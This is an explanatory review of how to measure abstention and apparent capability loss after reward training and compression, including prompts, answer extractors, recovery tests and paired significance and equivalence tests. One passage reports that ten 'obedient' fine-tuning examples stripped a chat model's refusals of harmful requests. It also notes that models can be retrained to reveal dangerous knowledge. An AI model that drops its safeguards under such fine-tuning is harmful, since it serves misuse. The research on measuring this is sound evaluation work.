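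In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how the simple reward affects abstention. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition problems. For testing, they used OpenAI's o3-mini to make similar problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and checked 246 of them by hand. They also used 600 unanswerable word problems written by people (UMWP) and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware), such as where all aliens are located. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know.

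On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models showed similar declines. The team then repeated the training with unanswerable problems in place of 10% of the data, and rewarded abstention on those. These are the abstention rates after each kind of training:

| Model | UMWP, standard | UMWP, with 10% | SelfAware, standard | SelfAware, with 10% |
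|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The change mostly cost 0 to 5 points of accuracy on answerable mathematics, but up to 10 points on one small competition set.

The high rates on SelfAware suggest that abstention carried over from the added training problems, which were all mathematical, but they don't show that the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones. All five answerable test sets were mathematical too, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would score close to 100% on SelfAware. The scoring also accepted only the exact phrase in the required format, so a model that explained why a problem had no solution but wrote something else in the answer box counted as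 failing to abstain.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues changed the reward without adding any cases where abstention was right (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, October 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to disprove false theorems, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. The model could propose a counterexample, which a program checked, or reply "NONE". Every training theorem was false, so "NONE" was never the right reply.

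The team first applied SFT on counterexamples, then GRPO with one of two rewards:

| Response to a false theorem | Partial-credit reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Example that meets every condition but doesn't break the theorem | 0.35 | 0 |
| "NONE" | −0.20 | 0 |

The partial-credit reward always gave a failed attempt a higher score than giving up, as long as the program could read the attempt, while the all-or-nothing reward gave both the same score.

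The two rewards led to about the same success on the target task, 49% with partial credit and 46% without, averaged over four runs, so a developer who looked only at that task would have had no reason to prefer either. But when Zouak and colleagues gave the models 347 true theorems in the format used for training, the model trained with partial credit recognised 33% as true, and the one trained without it recognised 66%. The original model had recognised 27%, and SFT had reduced this to zero.

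The gap nearly vanished when the prompt asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, with averages of 71% and 75%. The partial-credit reward had therefore mainly taught the model to attempt a counterexample whenever a prompt looked like its training data. But the more cautious model gave up on more false theorems in the main test run, 10% compared with 2% for the other. The team attributes the difference to the partial credit, but that reward also penalised "NONE" directly. A run with partial credit and no such penalty would show which mattered.

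A good abstention test pairs each unanswerable question with a similar-looking answerable one. It covers several subjects and uses formats both like and unlike the training data. The tester should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each kind of question, and have someone read a sample of the responses in case the model expresses doubt in unexpected words.

Developers often want a model to abstain less, because needless refusals annoy users. Abstaining less on answerable questions is a gain if the new answers are mostly right. Developers can judge a mixed result by deciding in advance how many right answers one wrong answer cancels out. Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, while the updated model gets 68 right and 32 wrong. The update is an improvement if a wrong answer cancels out less than about 0.36 of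 a right one. If it cancels out a whole right answer, the net score falls from 50 to 36, even though accuracy rises by 8 points.

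## Telling a lost ability from one that is harder to bring out

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026), the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 11.1% on GSM8K problems with one prompt, 54.4% with a reworded prompt, and 55.5% when the prompt included a worked example. The model had the same weights each time, so its skill at arithmetic can't have changed. The scoring program accepted only an answer written after four hash signs, and with the first prompt the model usually didn't use that format.

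After 100 steps of GRPO, the model scored between 72% and 76% with all three prompts, a gain of 64 points with the first prompt and 17 with the worked example. When a more lenient program scored the responses, falling back on the last number in each, the gain was only about 4 points with each prompt. Prompts, sampling settings and scoring programs can distort measured losses just as badly, so a developer has to check them before concluding that a model has lost an ability.

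### Which starting model to use

The right model for the comparison depends on the question:

| Comparison model | Question it answers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The pre-trained model | What has all the later training done? | It may score low only because it doesn't know the expected format, which hides losses |
| The checkpoint just before reward training, often an SFT model | What did the reward stage do? | It can't reveal damage from earlier stages |
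| An instruction-tuned version that the reward run did not start from | Which of the two models is better to use? | Differences between two separate training runs look like effects of the reward |

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports MATH-500 scores for three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 64.3% for the pre-trained model, 76.9% for SimpleRL-Zoo, which was reward-trained from it, and 82.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Reward training raised the score by 12.6 points. SimpleRL-Zoo still scores 6 points below the instruction-tuned version, but that gap isn't forgetting, because SimpleRL-Zoo never had the instruction tuning.

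Pre-trained models need extra help with the format. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave their pre-trained models a few worked examples solely to help with this. They still concluded that much of the improvement after reasoning training came from following instructions better. A simple check is to add examples to the starting model's prompt and see how far its score rises. A large rise means the original comparison was partly measuring familiarity with the format.

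### Prompts and answer formats

The template, the fixed text around each question, can skew a comparison between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the score before RL depended on the template, but that RL brought the model to roughly 40% with every template tested, given suitable training questions. A template that suits the starting model badly lowers its initial score, which exaggerates gains and can hide losses.

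Yue and colleagues gave each starting model the same prompt as its RL-trained counterpart. This keeps the input constant, but only the RL-trained model was trained with that prompt. In their case, any disadvantage to the starting models worked against their conclusion that these models do better than RL-trained ones when given many attempts. Another approach is to find the best prompt for each model. This is fair only if both models get the same number of candidate prompts and the developer chooses between them using questions that are not in the final test. Reporting both comparisons shows whether the result depends on how the prompts were chosen.

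Chang and colleagues asked the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answer after four hash signs, and 95% of its responses did. They then trained the model with a reward for correct answers in a LaTeX box, the usual format for mathematics. In four of five runs, the share of responses using the requested hash format fell to between 21% and 60%, and nearly all the others had a boxed answer instead. In the fifth run, the share rose slightly.

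The model had become worse at following an instruction, which is a real side effect, but a program that read only answers in the hash format would have recorded it as a collapse in arithmetic. Testing both models in both the old format and the rewarded one distinguishes these two problems.

Some losses remain when the answer format changes. In *R³L* (2026), GRPO on a different set of mathematics problems reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K score from 73.8% to 57.6% with boxed answers and from 66.5% to 47.4% with answers between tags. A preference for one of these formats can't explain a large fall in both.

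### How the program finds the answer

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored saved responses with several answer extractors, the programs that find the final answer in a response. One comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, its SimpleRL-Zoo version and 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The apparent effect of RL depended on where each extractor looked:

| Where the extractor looked | Change after RL, in points |
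|---|---|
| Only inside a box | +30.6 |
| In a box or a clearly stated answer in the text (Lyu's own) | +9.8 |
| In a box first, then for a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The starting model mostly wrote its answers in ordinary sentences, and after RL it put them in boxes. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lyu's extractor eliminated 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, it eliminated only 2%, so there is no standard correction.

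The same effect can hide a loss. Suppose the starting model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but the extractor finds only 40 of those answers. The updated model answers 60 correctly, and the extractor finds 57. The score rises by 17 points although the model now gets 10 more questions wrong.

A developer should report how often the extractor finds an answer in each model's responses, then score the same saved responses with a second extractor. Neither step requires running the models again. Someone should also read a sample of the responses in which the extractor found no answer. Harmon and colleagues saw code-trained models put their answers inside Python code, or reply with the number in an option instead of the option's letter. Even a carefully written extractor can fail. In a pilot with a Llama model, Lyu's extractor showed a loss of 19 points because RL had moved the answers to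 places it didn't search.

### Sampling and length

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that accuracy on mathematics tests varied by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Running one of the models on different computer clusters also changed it by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs.

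| Setting | Error it can produce | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Reward training often makes outputs less random, so a high temperature may hurt the starting model more and hide a loss | Try several settings on spare questions, then report results at a shared setting and at each model's best |
| Number of samples | With one response per question, luck can look like a gain or a loss | Repeat the test with new random seeds, at least ten times on a very small benchmark |
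| Length limit | Unfinished responses count as wrong, which penalises the model that writes more | Report how often each model hits the limit, and rerun those questions with a higher one |
| Hardware and software | A difference between systems looks like a difference between models | Run both models on the same system |

### Changing the prompt to recover an ability

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued early on that much forgetting leaves the old ability in place but makes it harder to bring out. A model has to infer from the prompt which task to do, and in their account fine-tuning skews this inference towards the new task. By altering the prompts, they recovered abilities that had seemed lost.

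A simple calculation shows how this could look in a test score. Let $q$ be the chance that the model attempts the right task, and $a$ its accuracy when it does. If it never gets the answer right otherwise, its score is

$$\text{score} = q \times a$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.95 and $a$ is 0.8 before training, for a score of 76%. If training reduces $q$ to 0.4, the score falls to 32%, but a prompt that restores $q$ to 0.9 brings it back to 72%. If training instead reduces $a$ to 0.34, the score with the original prompt is also 32%, but no prompt that only clarifies the task can raise the score above 34%.

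Worked examples in the prompt make the task clearer. InstructGPT's supervised model kept up with GPT-3 on DROP only when the prompt included them. The original and updated models need the same examples, because examples can also teach a task. If the gap between the models closes, the updated model probably had trouble recognising the task or its format. If both improve equally and the gap remains, the loss is still unexplained.

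Rephrasing or translating the prompt makes it look less like the training data. A model trained on English mathematics problems may treat any English question with numbers as a mathematics problem, but answer the same question normally in French. The starting model should get the translation too, since either model may be worse at French. One successful rewording shows that the model can still do the task, but several failures don't show that the ability is lost, because another rewording might work.

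Sampling many answers to the same problem shows whether correct ones have become rare or seem to have disappeared. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer "reachable" if it appears within a fixed number of attempts. The study compared a model trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, with its starting model on 300 mathematics problems. The score in normal use rose by 14.7 points, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 200 attempts fell by 13.3 points, or 40 problems. Doubling the number of attempts didn't recover any of them.

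If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1.5% (the 95% upper limit). This is strong evidence that the answer has become rare under that prompt, though another prompt might still bring it out. The test doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses among four options include the right answer 94% of the time.

### Retraining as a test

If an ability is still stored, a little training should bring it back faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They used facts about invented people, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned and when.

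Zheng and colleagues pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, they took copies from different points in this stage, retrained each on the questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in the copy from step 150 and to 96% in the copy from the end of training. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, so the model must still have stored them. They call this kind of drop in accuracy "spurious forgetting".

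In a safety example from the same study, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training it on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a stored ability, because the test included no harmless requests to check whether the model was refusing everything.

Skills are harder to test by retraining than facts are. Training on some arithmetic problems can teach a model to solve others, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the model still had the skill before retraining. The test needs a control, such as an early pre-training checkpoint that never had the skill, given the same amount of retraining.

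*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows why the control is useful. It applied the same RL training on synthetic school mathematics to different checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. A checkpoint from early in pre-training gained 0.4 points. A much later one scored only 2.5% before RL, which gave almost no indication of what it could quickly learn to do. It gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards, compared with 4.3 points with random ones.

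Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, briefly train the models before comparing them. Each model first gets RL on a single example to learn the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own responses. On reasoning tasks, this largely closed the gap between fine-tuned models and the models they came from. A developer could test an apparent loss the same way, but the result would measure what the model can do after extra training, which users won't give it.

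#### Hidden facts and eroded ones

The same training run can erase some knowledge and make other knowledge harder to bring out. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies whose answers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

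To explain this, they split the change in the model's raw output scores (logits) for each old fact $a$ after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all the old facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and $v_a(t)$ is the rest of the change for that particular fact. The average change favoured the new answers over the old ones. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The average change had hidden the facts, while the changes specific to each fact gradually damaged them.

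Palit and colleagues then tried a similar repair on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. They used singular value decomposition to find the largest component of each weight update. When they subtracted it, the model recalled most of the old facts again. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. After training on real products, recall had kept falling and never recovered by itself, so someone who only waited for a recovery would have concluded that the facts were lost.

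This edit would be a convenient test because it needs no retraining data. But these experiments, like Zheng and colleagues' experiments with biographies, used supervised training to add facts. They show that a large fall in performance can be mostly a loss of access, but they don't show how often this happens after reward training.

### Problems that earlier checkpoints solved

An ability can also appear during training and be missing at the end. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, call this temporal forgetting. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. Across GRPO and SFT runs, this was 6.4% to 56.1% of the questions in a benchmark. (The paper's abstract calls it a share of final errors, but the definition and the results use all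 questions.) For the GRPO runs, the percentages were:

| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.3 | 17.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 15.8 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.3 | 6.4 | 38.9 |

The GPQA figures are weak evidence of lost skill. Each question has four options, so independent random guessing at eight checkpoints would make 65% of the questions count as forgotten. The mathematics figures are more informative, but borderline problems inflate them too. The team took only the model's single most likely response from each checkpoint, so a tiny change in the weights could switch an answer between right and wrong. If a fifth of the problems had a 50% chance of being answered correctly at every checkpoint, that alone would make about 10% of all the problems count as forgotten.

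In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Li, Xu and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread over all eight. Spreading them raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct response by over 19 percentage points, or about six of the 30 problems. Some solutions had evidently become much rarer by the end of training.

Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern in agents in *Agentic-OPD*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search tool and saved a checkpoint every five steps, 100 in total. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 validation tasks, but 4,553 tasks, 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

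Requiring three successes excludes isolated flukes, but it is a weak filter with so many checkpoints. A task that each checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of solving would pass 88% of the time. It is also unclear how many of these tasks one model could solve reliably. When the team used distillation from old checkpoints to repair a 4-billion-parameter model, the model regained 60 of 2,000 questions but lost 45 others.

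Someone who has only the final model can sample it repeatedly on the problems that earlier checkpoints solved. Regular successes would mean the original failures were mostly bad luck, while no successes in hundreds of attempts would point to a real change.

### Does an ability count as lost if ordinary prompts don't reach it?

An ability that has become harder to bring out could be counted as lost because most people will never see it. A customer typing an ordinary question, or a company's software sending the same prompt thousands of times, won't translate the question or retrain the model to bring it out.

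Sampling many answers doesn't solve the problem either, unless there is a way to recognise the right one. In one of Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.3% of GSM8K questions correctly in normal use. At least one of eight samples was right for 44.7% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 18.7%. Unit tests could pick out a correct program, but a person asking for medical advice has no such check.

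One argument against judging a model's abilities by an ordinary prompt is that "ordinary prompt" is a loose standard. By that standard, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could hardly do school arithmetic with Chang and colleagues' first prompt, but regained the ability with a reworded question. Whether an ability is hidden or erased also affects how to repair it, since a clearer prompt or a few examples may restore a hidden ability, but the model has to relearn an erased one.

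Mistaking an ability that is harder to bring out for a lost one is most serious when the ability is dangerous. If a model no longer explains how to make a weapon when asked normally, but does so after training on ten examples, it would be reckless to call that knowledge lost, because anyone with access to the weights could bring it back.

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer has more reason to count an ability as lost than as harder to bring out if the model fails on every prompt in a realistic set fixed before seeing the results. The ability is then unavailable to users, even if a recovery test later finds it. Developers should use recovery tests to judge a claim that training has removed a dangerous ability, and one successful recovery is enough to refute it.

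## Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose a developer gives the starting model and the updated model the same 1,000 questions, having already ruled out unfair prompts and answer extractors. The starting model gets 800 right and the updated model gets 780. Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 78%, which could be damage from the update or just luck. The two totals can't settle this, but the results for individual questions can help:

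| | Updated model right | Updated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Starting model wrong** | 40 | 160 |

A flip is a question whose score changes between the two models. Here 100 questions flipped, and the updated model scored lower on 60 of them and higher on 40.

### Comparing the models question by question

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is then

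$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} = 0.0182$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A fall of 2 points is only 1.10 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a fall that large about 14% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.14). By the usual 5% threshold, the developer has found nothing.

But the models answered the same questions, and most of those were easy for both or hard for both. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947, which uses only the flips. If the update made the model neither better nor worse, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided version of the test computes the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses:

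$$p = \sum_{i=60}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} = 0.028$$

The same results now give a p-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.14, which is reasonable evidence of a real loss. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when accuracy is about 50% and 10% of questions flip, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

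The developer also needs to know how big the loss might be. With $b$ questions lost and $c$ gained out of $N$, an approximate 90% interval for the loss is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}$$

which gives a loss of 0.4 to 3.6 points. The unpaired interval would run from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 5.0.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same passage, and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the p-value in the example rises to about 0.07. If the developer samples four responses to each question, they should average the four scores for each question before comparing the checkpoints, because 1,000 questions with four responses each still count as 1,000 questions, not 4,000. The result also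 applies only to these two checkpoints, since another training run with the same recipe might cause new errors on different questions.

### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show preservation

Suppose the developer had used only 100 questions, and the updated model lost 6 correct answers and gained 4. Accuracy falls by the same 2 points, but the p-value is 0.38. The developer could truthfully report no significant drop, although the 90% interval runs from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 7.2. With few enough questions, a test will almost never show a significant drop, however badly the update damaged the model.

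To show that an ability has been preserved, the developer has to set an equivalence margin before running the test. This is the largest loss that still counts as "preserved". The developer then assumes that the loss is at least that large and looks for evidence against that assumption. In the standard equivalence test, TOST (two one-sided tests), the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin on both sides. A developer who is worried only about losses can ignore the limit on gains and test only whether any loss is smaller than the margin.

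Take a margin of 2 points and a different updated model that lost 30 of the 1,000 questions and gained 30. Its interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 1.3, so it passes, even though 6% of the questions flipped. The model with 60 losses and 40 gains fails, because its loss could be as large as 3.6 points. Looking for a drop and testing for preservation can give any combination of answers:

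| Questions | Lost | Gained | 90% interval for the loss, in points | Significant drop? | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | −1.3 to 1.3 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | −3.2 to 7.2 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 550 | 450 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes a real loss that is smaller than the developer decided to care about. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has similar examples. On 900 pairs of matching puzzles, McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for four models, but all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin would be far too wide for most claims that an ability survived an update.

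The right margin depends on how much harm the extra errors would do, which statistics alone can't determine. A 2-point margin allows up to 20 more wrong answers per 1,000, which may be fine for film trivia but unacceptable for drug doses. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval makes the test useless, because it is always possible to pick a margin wide enough to pass.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or included the per-question results needed to check equivalence.

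An equivalence test on total accuracy also doesn't show which questions changed. A model that gets 30 more algebra questions right and 30 more factual questions wrong has the same total, but it is worse for a user who relied on it for those facts. Even when the model passes the test, the developer should read the questions it no longer answers correctly and count them by subject.

### How many questions a test needs

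The power of a test is its chance of detecting a loss that is really there. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of questions needed is approximately

$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\frac{f}{\delta^2} \approx 6.18\,\frac{f}{\delta^2}$$

where $f$ is the share of questions that flip and $\delta$ is the true loss. If 10% flip, detecting a 1-point loss takes about 6,200 questions. Halving the loss to be detected quadruples the number needed, and more flips also make the test harder, because a small imbalance is harder to see among many changes:

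| Share of questions that flip | To detect a 1-point loss | To detect a 2-point loss | To detect a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 120 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 490 |

With only 1,000 questions and 10% flips, the running example had a little under a two-thirds chance of detecting a true 2-point loss.

The same formula, with $\delta$ set to the margin, gives the number of questions needed to show that a loss is smaller than the margin when the true change is zero. For a 2-point margin and 6% flips, this is about 930 questions. If the true loss is 1 point, it is only 1 point below the margin, and the test needs about four times as many questions.

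Singh used flip rates from public results on compressed models to estimate how many questions a 2-point margin would need, typically 2,164 for MMLU, 1,184 for GSM8K and 749 for GPQA. He presents these figures as giving an equivalence test 80% power, but the formula does that only for a one-sided test of whether the model got worse. If the test must also rule out a 2-point gain, the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more questions. GPQA-Diamond, with 198 questions, is far too small for a 2-point margin either way. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sensibly tests equivalence within 2 points on a set of 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, but not on an official test with only 77.

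Planning requires a guess at the flip rate, which the developer can check afterwards only with results for each question. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) compared full-precision and compressed models on 500 questions per benchmark, and the largest fall was 3.2 points. Their two-sided test could reliably detect losses of about 4.0 points or more if 10% of questions flipped, or 2.8 if 5% did. They hadn't saved the results for each question, so they couldn't tell which flip rate applied. They advise developers to decide in advance what size of loss they want to detect, and to report the numbers of questions lost and gained separately.

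### Testing many abilities at once

A developer who tests 20 abilities has 20 chances of a false alarm. If the benchmarks are independent, the update changed nothing and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, each needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly more sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

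The loss in the running example, with a p-value of 0.028, would no longer be significant under either method if it were the largest of 20. The correction also raises the number of questions needed to detect a 1-point loss with 10% flips from about 6,200 to 13,300. A reasonable compromise is to retest an ability with new questions whenever it shows a drop that is significant before correction, and to call the drop a loss only if it passes the corrected threshold or shows up again.

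The same approach works for subjects within a benchmark. Suppose that 12 of the 30 losses in the model that passed the equivalence test were in chemistry, and only one of the gains was. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of at least 12 losses in 13 flips would be 0.0017, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.005 for ten subjects. The model probably got worse at chemistry, even though it passed the equivalence test overall.

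If a developer claims that abilities were preserved only when the model passes on all 20 benchmarks, the 5% level needs no correction, because a model with a real loss on any benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. But an undamaged model with an 80% chance of passing each test will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about two and a half times as many questions on every benchmark. A developer with a limited budget may be better off requiring passes on only a few abilities and reporting intervals for the rest.

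### A degradation test from research on compression

Much of this work comes from research on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to flips as a measure of how much compression changes a model. In its main comparison, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

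Losses and gains nearly cancel out, even though a random change to a multiple-choice answer is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's stronger preference for its answer when it is right. When Llama2-70B answered an MMLU question correctly, its chosen option led the next one by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more often. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones.

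Dutta and colleagues proposed the share of flips as a measure of damage. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also happen when nobody has changed the model, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and software. They ran several versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. These are some of their results, with p-values from McNemar's test on all the questions together:

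| Version | Flips | Loss in points | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.3% | 0.0 | 0.63 |
| Same model on a different type of chip | 2.7% | −0.1 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8.7% | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored memory | 9.0% | 0.8 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.7 | Below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions had almost the same share of flips, but only one got worse. The balance between losses and gains is therefore better evidence of damage than the number of flips.

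Kübler and colleagues combine results across benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test adds up all the losses and gains, which works best when the damage is spread evenly. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance would produce a sign that strong among that many benchmarks. Fisher's method combines the p-values, so several weak signs of a loss can together provide stronger evidence. For example, two independent benchmarks with p-values of 0.08 each give a combined p-value of 0.04.

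The method flags a model if any of three p-values is below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. This matters for the paper's most striking claim, that the method can detect a loss of only 0.3 points. The p-values for that loss, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. None is below 0.017, the threshold after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The evidence for the 0.8-point loss in the table is much stronger.

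#### What carries over to reward training

McNemar's test works for any two models that answer the same questions, so a developer can use it unchanged after reward training. When scores aren't just right or wrong, or are averages over several responses, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. It swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions thousands of times and counts how often swapping produces a loss at least as large as the observed one.

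Pooling is riskier after reward training, because gains on the target task can hide losses elsewhere. Suppose a model loses 20 mathematics questions and gains 120, but loses 80 French questions and gains 30. The pooled counts, 100 lost and 150 gained, suggest a clear improvement, even though the French results alone are very strong evidence of a loss. The developer should leave the target task out of any pooled test and rely more on the max-drop test or on separate tests with a correction.

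Kübler and colleagues' advice on saving computation may not suit reward training. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature and found that nearly half of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro always got the same score. The remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the flips between right and wrong answers caused by two kinds of compression. Compression acts much like random noise, so it mostly affects questions where the model was already undecided. Reward training pushes the model in a particular direction and could spoil answers that used to be reliable. A developer who drops questions to save computation should therefore keep a good sample of those that the starting model always got right.

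Finally, the developer should compare two runs of the starting model to learn how many flips to expect without any update. Kübler and colleagues saw flip rates of 1.3% to 2.8% at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the MMLU-Pro answers flipped.

### What changed in published models

In the largest comparison of this kind, Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair from before and after a stage of training. Their 2025 preprint used 12 public benchmarks, divided into almost 100 smaller tests, and the 2026 version added six sets of mathematics problems. They count losses and gains separately because new knowledge doesn't make up for lost knowledge, as when a model remembers one American president but forgets another.

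Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so some flips come from guessing. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. They estimate the share lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

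and subtract this from the observed share of losses, counting any negative result as zero. The correction for gains is the same size, so it leaves the net change alone unless one of the results reaches zero.

Suppose a model's accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test falls from 80% to 70% because it loses 10% of the questions and gains none. The chance share is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, so the other 8% is forgetting. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match its formula.) If the questions in the running example had four options, the correction would reduce the losses from 6% to 4.5% and the gains from 4% to 2.5%.

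The correction also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. In addition, it multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the updated model's error rate on the whole test, although questions that needed a guess before will often need one again. Suppose an unchanged model has 80% accuracy and guesses afresh each time. It would answer 73.3% of the questions from knowledge and guess on the other 26.7%, so 5% of the questions would go from right to wrong by luck. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, so the remaining 3.7% would wrongly count as forgetting. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which reduces the error, but low forgetting figures in this study still call for caution.

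#### Losses by stage and subject

These are the ranges across models for each stage, as average percentages of questions after the correction:

| Stage of training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a pre-trained model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
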